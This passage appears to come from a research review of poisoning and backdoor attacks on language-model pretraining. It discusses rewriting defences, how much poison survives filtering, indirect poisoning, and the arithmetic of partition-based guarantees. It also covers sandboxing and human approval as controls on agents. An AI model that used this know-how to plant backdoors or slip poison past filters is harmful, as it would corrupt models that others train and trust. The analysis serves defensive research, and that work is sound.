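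Rewriting therefore seems most useful against backdoors with strange-looking triggers and much less useful against opinions in ordinary prose. The agent poison is also ordinary prose, and nobody appears to have tested rewriting on it. The researchers also didn't pretrain models on the rewritten text, so the survival rates don't show how much harm would remain. A direct test would be to pretrain matched models on original and rewritten versions of the same poisoned collection, including poison from an attacker who expects the rewriting.

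#### Indiscriminate harm

These attacks all either leave general ability intact or limit the damage to triggered inputs. It is unclear how much poison it would take to make a language model worse overall. If the gradient-based explanation is right, an indiscriminate attack should be much harder than a backdoor, because clean text constantly trains the abilities that the attacker wants to damage. The attack's success should then depend more on the poison's share of the training data than on the number of poisoned examples.

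One result suggests pretraining tolerates a fair amount of odd text. Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments altered 1.8% of the training tokens, some of them with gibberish and repeated passages. The resulting model answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated test questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the unaltered model. But the experiments weren't meant to cause harm, and text designed to do so could be far more damaging. A proper test would compare such text with the same amount of harmless filler, at shares from 0.001% to several per cent of the training tokens, and check whether any damage remains after post-training.

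#### A feasible set for web text

For images, Γ can be a fixed list of rules about pixel values, but an attacker who posts a text x on the web cannot be sure what will reach the training collection. The collection receives either nothing or a processed version R(x), which may be shortened or rewritten. The model learns from R(x), much as a head on a frozen encoder learns only from φ(x).

Suppose each of n posts gets through with probability p. The expected number of poisoned documents is np, and if the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). With an expected 250 documents and a small p, this is about 16, so the attacker could predict the total quite well without knowing which posts would survive. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because a single rule that catches one post might catch all of them.

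A formal feasible set would also have to include poisoned data that contains no examples of the planted behaviour, which a filter searching for such examples would miss. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows that this indirect poisoning works on language models, and presents it as a way for owners to trace the use of their data.

Guarantees are even harder to obtain. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the data among many models that vote on the answer. To withstand 250 added documents, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models. Splitting the 260 billion tokens that trained Souly and colleagues' largest model among 501 models would give each about 519 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for models with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the original.

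Filtering offers no such guarantee, and because small doses of poison can work, a filter can fail even if it misses only a small share of the poisoned documents. If a filter removed 98% of 25,000 poisoned documents, 500 would remain, twice as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to find recent additions. These measures could reduce the amount of poison without identifying it, but some legitimate text would be lost too.

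Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than relying on clean data. A developer can restrict what the agent may do, run it in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky steps. These controls don't depend on finding the poison or guessing the trigger, but they protect only against harmful actions that the controls or the person can detect.
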